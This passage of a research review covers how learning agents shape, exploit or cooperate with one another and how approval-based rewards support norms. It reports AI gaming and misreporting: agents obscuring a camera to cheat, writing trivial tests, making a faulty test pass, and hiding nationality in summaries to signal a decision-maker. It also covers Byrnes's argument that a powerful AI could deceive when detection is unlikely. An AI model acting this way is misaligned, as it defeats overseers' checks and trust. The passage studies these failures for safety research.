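In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often, then much less. It held that lower rate for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. The partner ended with 0.10 points per round, although it could have guaranteed itself 1 point by always defecting, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The shaper had led its partner into a policy that a better learner would have abandoned.

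Shaping had the opposite effect in the stag hunt. Nine of ten pairs without a shaper settled on hunting hare, while all five pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stag, and both agents gained equally. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper pursued only its own reward, but in the stag hunt that reward was highest when both agents cooperated.

Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained mutual cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but only by changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The independent learner, whose payoffs stayed the same, then earned 2.86 points per round. When the shaper instead received the sum of both payoffs, there was an equilibrium in which it cooperated while its partner defected. These results fit Meulemans and colleagues' account, since no shaper in these experiments faced another shaper.

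An independent learner that received a summary of the current episode did not gain the same influence as the shaper, so extra information did not explain the shaper's success. The experiments used one small model that chose a single word in each round, so they do not show what shaping would look like in conversation.

### Gifts that nobody sees

Agents can respond to help only if they notice it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards used a grid game in which an agent can't tell that it has been helped. The game is called the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each agent earns another point when both doors are open. For either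 agent to earn that extra point, the first must drop the key after using it. When the other agent finds the key, it can't tell whether anyone has used it.

This is a severe credit assignment problem, because the reward for dropping the key arrives only after the other agent has found the key, reached its own door and opened it. If the other agent has not yet learned to do this, dropping the key earns no reward. It is not a social dilemma, because an agent that has already used the key loses nothing by dropping it.

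Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, several of them designed to assign credit within teams. All of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Ordinary policy-gradient agents could learn the task when they were also told their own last action, apparently because they could then connect the later reward with having dropped the key. The more elaborate algorithms the researchers tried still failed.

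Even the successful agents varied greatly in how often they cooperated. Malenfant and Richards therefore derived a correction to the policy gradient that accounts for how the shared reward changes as the other agent learns. They also tried a version in which each agent used its own policy in place of its partner's, because they expected both agents to end up with the same policy. This "self-correction" gave the most stable learning. LOLA reached a similar median success rate but was less stable, and over all of training it did worse than the uncorrected policy gradient.

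The agents could therefore cooperate here because they remembered their own actions, and learning awareness made that cooperation more reliable. The self-correction no longer contains any information about the partner, so its success is only weak evidence that anticipating how others learn is useful. Unlike LOLA, it also requires a reward that the designer can split into individual and shared parts.

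### The same method serves extortion

The main objection to learning awareness is that a selfish agent will use it to maximise its own reward, which against a weaker learner often means extortion. The table shows how independent learners fared in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The figures for M-FOS and the Reciprocator come from Zhou and colleagues' tournament. Mutual defection gives a reward of −2 in the first three rows and 1 in the last.

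| Learning-aware agent | Independent learner with its own kind | Independent learner with this agent | Learning-aware agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −1.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.03 |
| Garcia Segura's shaper | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |

One defence of extortion is that the extorted learner may still be better off than under mutual defection. Learners paired with LOLA were better off, and those paired with M-FOS were barely so, because M-FOS kept nearly all the gain. The language model was worse off, losing nine tenths of its reward. Strict extortion has to leave the partner a reason to cooperate, but a shaper can take more than that if its partner has stopped trying alternatives.

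Another reply is that extortion disappears once both agents are learning-aware. Foerster and colleagues found that an independent learner would gain by switching to LOLA, and that two LOLA agents did better still, scoring −1.04 each. A more advanced LOLA agent, which anticipated its partner's use of LOLA, gained nothing from exploiting an ordinary LOLA agent. The researchers did not test attackers that search more widely for weaknesses.

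This reply depends on the agents being roughly equal. Zhou and colleagues warn that learning-aware methods could widen the gap between those with more computing power and those with less. M-FOS, for instance, requires many practice runs against a partner that can be reset. A company could do this with a model it can copy, but not easily with a rival's private system.

The Reciprocator shows that an agent can influence a partner's learning without extortion, but the Reciprocator's added reward discourages exploitation. Advantage Alignment agents fall in between, because they resist greedy partners but take more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the environment reward alone gives a selfish agent no reason to spare a partner it can safely exploit.

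Other agents can't shape an agent through further updates if its developers stop training it before deployment, but Weis and colleagues' agents could still be extorted because they adapted within an episode. An opponent can also exploit a fixed policy without changing it, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B. The best protection in these experiments was a policy that cooperates with cooperators and withdraws cooperation from defectors. Even a selfish agent trained specifically against this policy earned the most reward by cooperating.

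## Approval predicted by a trained model

A designer who can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it can collect judgements of behaviour, train a model to predict them, and use the model's output as reward. This reward's effect on cooperation depends mainly on those judgements, which may come from people, from the agents themselves, or from a judge who assesses an action before its results are known.

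### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output a score, fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers output a to output b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))/β))

Here r is the score and β sets how noisy the judgements are. With β = 1, judges choose an output that scores 1 point higher 73% of the time and one that scores 2 points higher 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

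Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train language models on people's preferences, has two stages. In the first, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, people compare them, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the second, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this training.

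A reward model trained on judges' comparisons favours cooperation only if the judges did. Suppose judges compare rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from one player's side, and the formula and training loop are the same whichever standard they use. If they go by that player's own points, they prefer exploiting a cooperator, which earns 5, to mutual cooperation, which earns 3, and a policy trained on the resulting scores learns to defect. If they go by the pair's total, they prefer mutual cooperation (6) to exploiting a cooperator (5), and being exploited (5) to mutual defection (2), so cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.

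If the designer adds the second score to the environment reward, the score works like a prosocial reward. The comparisons don't determine how many points of environment reward a point of approval is worth, so the designer has to choose the weight on approval separately. If judges see only one agent's answer to one user, as is common with language models, they can't account for harm to other agents that the answer doesn't reveal.

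### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Training against a reward model favours the outputs the model scores highest, including those it overrates. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy was optimised harder against a small model, its score from the large one first rose and then fell, which researchers call over-optimisation.

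Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. A model with 70 billion parameters judged the comparisons, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers generated 8,192 answers, used a small model to pick the best of N, and checked the choice with the large model. They measured optimisation by the policy's divergence from its starting point, which for best of N is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.2 for two answers and 8 for 8,192.

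In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most roughly √min(K, log M), where K is the divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm. Adding comparisons therefore extends the safe range very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion.

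In the experiments, the best gain for each number of comparisons closely followed this square-root curve. With the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The judge was a model rather than a person, and the researchers selected or reweighted finished answers without training a policy on the scores.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards for meeting written criteria. A cheap language model acted as the judge, and a stronger one checked the results every 20 steps. On medical questions, the cheap judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why one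 score fell while the other rose, but the stronger judge may also make errors that change as the policy changes.

The cheap judge was a general language model that had not been trained on comparisons, but its criteria were as fixed as a reward model's scores. A policy can learn to satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the answer says. When the researchers randomly removed about half the criteria at each step, the fall on science questions shrank to 16.4 points. The random removal made the reward harder to exploit without making the judge more accurate.

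An inaccurate reward model does not always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every output by the same amount but still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they favour behaviour that the policy can learn. If every approved clip of Cleanup shows an agent standing by the river, for example, a reward model might learn to predict approval for standing there, and agents trained on it could stand by the river without cleaning it.

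Developers can correct some of these errors by collecting new judgements of the behaviour that training produces. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

### A classifier fitted to the agents' own sanctions

The judgements can also come from the agents being trained. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Classifier Norm Model, in which each agent has a classifier that predicts what the group would punish. Agents punish one another with a beam, and every agent learns of every punishment in the group. When an agent has another in range, using the beam counts as disapproval and not using it counts as approval.

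For each opportunity, let c be what the agent saw, z be 1 if it punished and 0 if it didn't, and Ψ(c) be the classifier's predicted probability of punishment. With M opportunities, training minimises

L = −(1/M) × Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))].

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9, an opportunity adds about 0.1 to the sum when the agent punished and 2.3 when it didn't.

The classifier's output then determines an added reward for using the beam:

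| | Classifier predicts disapproval (Ψ ≥ 0.5) | Classifier predicts approval (Ψ < 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent punishes | +α | −β |
| Agent does not punish | 0 | 0 |

This reward is given to agents for punishing as the group does, and they get nothing extra for complying. They learn to comply because others punish them when they don't. One hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the agent for 25 steps. The added reward encourages agents to punish, which addresses the second-order free-rider problem. Unlike a prosocial reward, it doesn't require agents to know one another's rewards.

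The classifier can also strengthen a weak pattern. Punishments are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues gave them the same total weight in training as the far more common cases in which an agent did not punish. An ideal classifier then predicts disapproval of any behaviour that agents punish more often than average. If agents punish 3% of the time overall but 5% of the time when the target has just been free-riding, the classifier's output for free-riders is about 0.63. Punishing them therefore earns the added reward, even though agents still leave them alone 95% of the time, and the pattern grows stronger as agents punish free-riders more.

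### Two games with several possible norms

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents have to agree on a goal as well as share the work. In the first, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as one split evenly among three. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.

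The second game is a variant of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster when there is much more of one kind than the other, so agents that clean both equally gain nothing. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of what it last planted or cleaned, and may turn grey after eating. The classifier receives only one frame, so it depends on these colours to identify which agents have been free-riding.

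The researchers ran 20 seeds of the berry game and 10 of the Cleanup variant, comparing groups with the classifier to groups with no added reward for punishing. Groups with the classifier had a higher collective return in both games, even after the penalties for being punished. They also concentrated more on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution. Total punishment stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the Cleanup variant, so the gain came from a change in how agents used punishment rather than from less fighting.

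Some runs settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't, the classifier learns to label planting other colours as disapproved. Coordinating on blue is not the best outcome, because an all-blue field gives 1 point per berry, while an all-red or all-green one gives an average of 1.5. But the growth rates suggest that blue is still about twice as good as an even mix of colours, leaving aside the time spent planting.

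### What the classifier needs

The ablations cover only the Cleanup variant, with ten runs of each version. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps in this game and 100 million in the berry game, while the policies went on learning. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the collective return rose sharply and then fell.

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Once agents stop free-riding, the classifier sees few examples of it and may stop predicting the group's disapproval. Alternatively, agents that are still exploring may punish cooperators by accident, and the classifier then learns to predict disapproval of cooperation. In either case, the designer has to decide when to freeze the classifier. The researchers froze it once its accuracy passed 90%. A frozen classifier can't adapt if the group later needs a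 different norm.

When each agent learned only from the punishments it had observed itself, groups did better than without the classifier but worse than with public information. The balance between α and β mattered less. The penalty for punishing out of line was normally twice the reward for punishing in line, and setting them equal lowered the collective return only slightly.

These results show that predicted group approval can support cooperation when violations are easy to see. In the berry game, the designers changed how quickly agents turned grey because agents had begun recolouring berries needlessly to avoid looking like free-riders. Detecting violations that leave no visible trace, such as taking more than a fair share over several minutes, would need a classifier that sees more than one frame.

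### Rules that serve no purpose

A norm against a harmless act can help agents learn to enforce useful norms. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied a foraging game with 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. A berry is normally worth 4 points, but starting 100 steps after an agent eats the poisonous kind, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry was responsible.

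Agents could punish with a beam that took 20 points from the agent using it and 35 from the target. One set of groups had no rules. In another, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a colour that only the others could see, and anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15 after the 20 lost by using the beam. A third set had this rule and a "silly rule" that marked agents for eating one harmless kind of berry. The game applied the marks, so agents had to learn to enforce and obey the rules but did not have to work out what the rules were.

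Groups with the taboo on poisonous berries learned to avoid them better than groups without it. Adding a second taboo, the silly rule, made agents learn to punish and comply faster and more reliably, with the clearest benefit in the middle of training. The published version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports that the second taboo also raised overall returns, even though each successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points.

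The explanation is that the silly rule gives agents more practice at punishing. An agent that hasn't yet learned to recognise marks gains from using the beam only if more than 4 in 7 of its targets are marked. If agents eat every kind of berry equally often and stay marked until punished, an agent reaches that chance of being marked after about 20 berries with one taboo and about 10 with two. Punishing therefore becomes worthwhile sooner with two taboos, and the skill is the same whichever rule the target broke.

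This game isn't a social dilemma, since berries are plentiful and avoiding poison benefits the agent itself. The game also rewards the punisher, which removes the second-order free-rider problem. The study therefore provides evidence about how agents learn to enforce rules, but it doesn't show that silly rules would help a group that has no incentive to punish.

### Inferring norms without sanctions

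Agents can also infer norms from what others do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) had agents assume that everyone else follows a shared set of rules and work out which rules best explain the others' behaviour. The agents chose from 68 candidate rules, such as a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to act when more than 30% of the river is dirty.

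After each observed action, an agent updates its belief in each candidate rule by Bayes' theorem:

new belief ∝ chance of the action if the rule holds × old belief

Suppose an agent starts with a 5% belief in the territory rule and repeatedly sees others pass by apples on foreign land. If each such observation is twice as likely when the rule holds as when it doesn't, the belief reaches 63% after five observations and 96% after nine.

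In 13 runs, a learner watched three experienced agents follow five rules and learned most of the rules within 300 steps. Reinforcement learning from sanctions takes millions of steps, but the comparison is uneven because these agents started with a list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of their environment. By the end, the learner had identified 83% of the rules the experienced agents followed, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the errors were minor, such as accepting a rule to clean at 40% dirt when the actual threshold was 30%.

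The learner could mistake failure to comply with a rule for the absence of that rule. One rule required farmers to pay the cleaner in apples, but they often couldn't catch up with the cleaner. The learner's belief in that rule averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps.

With the five rules in force, agents earned more in total and far fewer apple fields ran out of apples. Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with new ones that knew no rules. The ban on picking too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties tended to disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because each duty applied to only a few agents, so new agents saw fewer examples of it. Groups that started with no shared rules came to agree on some, though many of these served no purpose.

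Agents in these experiments complied because the designers gave them a penalty for breaking any rule they believed in. No agent punished another. Such a penalty can make cooperation the better choice, as the 3-point penalty for defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't affect an agent whose owner leaves it out. Oldenburg and Tan point out that sanctions matter when a designer can't control the other agents' motives.

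### Approval before the results are known

Reward models usually score finished outputs, and an agent that acts over many steps may find a way to make the final result look good. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method in which a judge approves or disapproves of each action according to how useful it is likely to be, before seeing what it leads to. The agent maximises only

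reward for this step + approval of this step

and ignores all later rewards, as if its discount factor were zero. Foresight comes from the judge, so training gives the agent no incentive to follow a long plan whose value the judge can't see.

One test of MONA, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game with two boxes. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns to block the camera with one box first, so that it can push both boxes in and earn 2 points. An agent trained with MONA pushes in one box, as intended, because blocking the camera earns nothing at that step and the judge doesn't approve of it.

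In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial test cases, which let poor code earn a high reward. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests.

MONA's protection depends on the judge not using actual results. In a third test, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, while MONA did not. But the hidden signals returned when approval came from passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and scoring the outcome, because the model learned to communicate with the frozen copy.

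MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. It also rules out good strategies that the judge fails to recognise, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### Replacing the ideal judge

In Camera Dropbox, the judge's approval was calculated from a policy already known to behave well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this calculation with a learned judge made of two classifiers. One predicts the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other predicts the probability that it belongs to the camera trick. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

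| Training | Used the camera trick | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the ideal judge | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned judge | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. Longer training might produce the intended behaviour or bring back the trick. The low success rate is also inconclusive, since it may be due to too little training, a poor judge, or both.

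### What this suggests for groups

The MONA experiments and Heath's extension each train a single agent, so any conclusion about groups has to be inferred from the form of the reward. Retaliation doesn't deter an agent that ignores later rewards. So even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, approval for cooperating has to outweigh the whole immediate gain from defecting, as it would in a single round. The judge can take retaliation into account on the agent's behalf, but a judge concerned only with that agent's success would still approve of exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

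In Cleanup, such approval could solve the problem that caused the per-step difference reward to fail, because a judge who knows that cleaning leads to apples can approve of cleaning immediately.

Ignoring later rewards should also remove the incentive for extortion, because an agent trained only on the current step's reward gains nothing from influencing what its partners learn. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive of its own to teach them to cooperate.

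The loan experiment suggests that the protection could fail in a group if the judge waits to see how other agents respond before approving an action. An agent could then earn approval by steering the other agents, as the summariser did with the frozen decision-maker. To prevent this, the judge would have to predict the other agents' responses instead of observing them, which becomes harder as those agents learn.

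## How learned approval differs from approval by peers

Peer approval and learned approval can both reward an agent for cleaning the river in Cleanup, but they work differently when the agent is alone. Suppose one agent is at the river while the other four eat in the orchard, too far away to see it. Cleaning earns it nothing directly, and going back to the orchard would earn it g points in apples. Approval makes cleaning the better choice only if

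d × S > g.

Here S is the size of the reward or penalty, and d is how much choosing to clean changes the agent's chance of receiving it. With peers, d depends on whether they find out what the agent did and respond to it, while with a trained model it depends on how well the model distinguishes cleaning from the agent's other possible actions.

If free-riding gains an agent 3 points, a 50-point fine deters it when the chance of being fined is above 6%. If nobody will ever find out, that chance is zero, so no fine is large enough to deter it.

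| | Peer approval | Learned approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The other agents | A model fitted to earlier judgements |
| What the judge gains from cleaning | More apples | Nothing |
| Who pays for judging | The agent that rewards or punishes | The designer |
| Effect when no peer is near | None, unless the act leaves a trace | The same as at other times, if the model scores every step |
| How the agent can influence the judge | Hiding, returning favours, retaliating | Finding behaviour that the model overrates |
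| When norms change | Peers can adjust as they learn | The designer has to retrain the model |
| Typical failure | Peers stay silent or punish for their own gain | The model rewards appearances |

### Interests and costs

The agents in the orchard eat the apples that cleaning makes possible, so they have a reason to approve of cleaning without a designer's instruction. But each agent benefits only from the apples it eats. In the two-agent Cleanup experiment with LIO, one agent rewarded its partner for cleaning and ate almost all the apples itself. A reward model gains nothing from the apples, so it can also reward behaviour that no peer has a reason to reward, such as giving the cleaner a turn in the orchard. However, it reproduces the preferences of the people whose judgements trained it, and they may have interests of their own.

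Peers also lose a point each time they impose a fine, so each agent would rather leave the fining to another. Approval from a model takes no points from any agent and is not counted in the collective return, whereas fines lower that return. Two groups that clean equally well can therefore have different collective returns, and neither return includes what the designer spent on collecting judgements.

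### The unobserved agent

A designer can have a model score every step of training, including the steps when an agent is alone. If reward for cleaning comes only from peers who are present, an agent that cleans in company and eats apples when alone earns more than one that always cleans, so training favours it. If a model scores every step, free-riding while alone also loses approval, and the agent gains nothing by checking whether anyone is near. Peers can have a similar effect if free-riding leaves a trace that they can judge later, like the colours in Vinitsky and colleagues' games.

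Scoring every step is not enough if the scores are wrong. Suppose a model gives 4 points of approval whenever it classifies a step as cleaning, which it does for 90% of real cleaning and 10% of ordinary apple-picking. Cleaning then earns 3.2 points more approval on average, which outweighs the 3 points from apples. But if the agent finds a way of picking apples that the model classifies as cleaning 90% of the time, cleaning earns no more approval than picking apples that way. Training tends to produce this behaviour because the agent gets both the apples and the approval. This is over-optimisation in a new setting.

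### Influencing the judge and following new norms

Peers respond to how an agent treats them. The agent can return their favours or retaliate when they punish it, and a learning-aware agent can teach its partners to accept less than an equal share. A reward model does not respond to favours or threats, but the agent can still influence it indirectly if the designer retrains the model on judgements of the agents' current behaviour.

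A model cannot follow a change of norms without retraining. If the group starts taking turns at the river, peers can learn to approve of the new arrangement, while an unchanged model goes on rewarding agents for cleaning out of turn. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026), who researches the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, describes a general dilemma for a system that shapes what an agent wants by labelling behaviour as good or bad. If the system keeps labelling, the agent eventually reaches situations, perhaps created by new technology, where the labels no longer match what the designer meant. If it stops, the agent goes on learning about the world, and its earlier training gradually loses its meaning.

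The Classifier Norm Model freezes its classifier, which is one answer to a version of this choice. Byrnes finds both freezing and updating unacceptable at first sight, but if he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating, as human societies already do.

### Reward from a peer's answers

An agent's reward can depend on a peer even if the peer gives no approval. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. Each model answered every problem 12 times. Model A earned 1 point for each answer that matched model B's most common answer to that problem and 0 for each that did not, and model B earned points in the same way from model A's answers.

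This setup resembles peer approval in that the reward comes from another agent that is learning at the same time. But model B never sees model A's answers, does not choose whether to reward them, and gives up nothing when they are rewarded. The reward is not learned approval either, because nobody has trained a model to predict approval. The task is not a social dilemma, because neither model gains by disagreeing with the other.

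The two models are in effect playing a coordination game, and they can coordinate on an error. If both answered 0 to every problem, each would earn the highest possible reward. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one correct answer and one wrong one, where the models answer correctly with probabilities p_A and p_B. Both models end up giving the correct answer if p_A + p_B is above 1 and the wrong answer if it is below 1.

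Suppose two models each train on the other's most common answer, and model A is right 90% of the time and model B 20%. Model B's accuracy therefore rises, while model A's falls at first. Model B changes faster because a model whose answers vary more learns more from the reward. If each model gives three answers per problem, model B's accuracy at first rises almost four times as fast as model A's falls, and both end up correct. If model B had instead trained on its own most common answer, it would have become more likely to give a wrong answer.

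The best version of the method paired models from different families and gave one of them reworded questions. It raised four models' average scores on seven benchmarks by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points, and all four did slightly better than the same models trained with the correct answers. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less at the end of training had a larger advantage over models trained on their own most common answers. Some of those self-trained models collapsed late in training, as training increasingly reinforced their wrong answers.

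For learned approval, a judge is more useful when its errors differ from the agent's. A reward model built from the same base model as the policy may share the policy's blind spots. Independent judges can converge on the correct answer to a mathematics problem, but norms often have no correct answer. The agents that came to punish one another for not planting blue berries agreed on a norm that none of them would have chosen.

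### Approval that works without an audience

Human approval combines features of both kinds. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, proposes that the human brain has a reward signal he calls Approval Reward. The signal is strongest when two people are interacting and paying attention to each other. A person receives positive reward if the other seems to feel good and negative reward if the other seems to feel bad. The signal also occurs when a person only imagines what someone absent would think. According to Byrnes, this is why people follow norms and take pride in doing so even when nobody is watching.

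*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the example of a large spider to explain how a thought could produce reward. Suppose a brain penalises only the sight of a spider. A person who sees one can then end the penalty by closing their eyes, and learns to do so. To prevent this, the reward function itself has to generalise, so that knowing a spider is near triggers the same penalty as seeing it. Ordinary learning from rewards would not be enough, because the brain would eventually learn to distinguish the two situations.

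Likewise, if only visible peers can penalise the agent at the river, it can end the penalty by moving out of their sight. In both peer approval and Approval Reward, the judgements come from other people, but a person with Approval Reward has learned to predict those judgements, and the prediction applies the penalty even when the person is alone.

Byrnes hypothesizes that the signal comes from a few cell groups in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but nobody has yet identified them. People may well care about imagined judgements even if he is wrong about the circuit. The account is also better at explaining why people comply with a norm than why they punish those who break it. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so people may need some other motive, such as anger at a personal loss, to start punishing.

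### Penalising lies and penalising detected lies

Byrnes contrasts Approval Reward with a robot whose designer secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and to deceive them when that helps. The button depends on what the designer notices, whereas Approval Reward in humans depends on the person's own thoughts and plans, which are much harder to hide from the reward signal.

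Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, makes the same point about lying. In training, a penalty for lying is the same signal as a penalty for getting caught lying, whichever the designer intended, because the penalty arrives only when someone detects the lie. This is true even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second sounds like a bad one. If a lie gains the agent 1 point and detection takes away 10, the agent earns more by telling every lie that has less than a 10% chance of detection.

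The point applies less to a simulated game such as Cleanup, where the designer can record every use of the cleaning beam and so reward cleaning itself, whether or not anyone notices it. But whether an agent is lying depends on what it believes, and whether it is free-riding depends on whose turn it is to clean. A judge has to infer these from outward signs, which the agent can learn to produce.

Building Approval Reward into an AI system might not remove this problem. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines a system that seeks the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh approves of some dishonest behaviour as well as honest behaviour, so the system may learn to seem honest. Byrnes thinks this is easier to learn than honesty because it directly affects how Hugh reacts.

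Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that develops from something the system already enjoys. For example, a system that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding might come to admire others who seek the truth, and then take pride in being truthful itself. He is unsure how this works in people, and he concedes that it looks like a convoluted way to make a machine honest.

### Approval and unequal power

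Fines and praise work in Cleanup partly because the agents are equals. Byrnes asks in the same notes whether approval would still restrain an AI system far more powerful than the people who judge it. He presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues as follows:

1. Approval restrains people largely through the prospect of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and imagines his shame.
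2. This picture comes to mind only because getting caught seems at least slightly possible.
3. A sufficiently capable agent could find dishonest plans with practically no chance of detection.
4. Nothing would then hold it back. Approval can produce cooperation among agents of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a superintelligent system treat people well.

Greater power can lower d in the formula above by helping an agent hide its actions, and S by leaving others unable to hurt the agent even when they catch it. The pessimist adds that an agent that wanted admiration could get it by brainwashing its judges.

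Most of the experiments with sanctions provide little evidence about this argument because all the agents could sanction one another equally. In one exception, an ordinary learner could not give rewards, and the LIO agent defected against it while rewarding it for cooperating. This result fits the fourth step, although the agents differed in their power to give rewards, not in their ability to avoid detection.

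The optimist rejects the first step. Approval also leads people to take pride in certain virtues, whether or not anyone finds out. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can neither catch them nor fall for a trick. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he readily disagrees in public with people who will think less of him for it, provided he is confident that he is right. If he were driven by fear of disapproval, he would worry less about the lie and be more reluctant to disagree. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and is afraid of failing at that.

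The pessimist replies that such pride needs at least occasional contact with real approval and consequences. People tend to become unstable or behave badly when they have no social contact, or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power. But Byrnes also says Lee's power was not absolute, so the case does not show what happens when nobody can object.

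The optimist then suggests that a designer might find what makes people need this contact and change it in a machine. The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma. Without new approval, a person's internal predictor resembles a frozen reward model, whose lessons lose their meaning as the person's understanding changes. Updating the predictor with new approval makes it depend again on judgements that may differ from what people intended.

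Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme difference in power, but only under certain conditions. His evidence is mostly introspection and examples from human life, and no human has had the kind of power he is concerned with. The pessimist's argument is stronger as an account of what peer approval requires, which is that someone can detect the behaviour and respond to it. Learned approval does not require the agents to be equals, but the designer has to keep control of the judge and the training.

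### Do language models respond to disapproval?

Byrnes expects agents trained purely by reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers add it, which nobody yet knows how to do. He thinks language models already show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, because they learn by imitating people. He takes no side in the dispute over whether that behaviour will last as the models become more capable.

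Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 language-model agents to test how agents respond when they see a teammate's cheating accepted or rejected. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially for the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

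Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most versions, an automatic check labelled code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it failed. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, and 4% if it contained only honest work.

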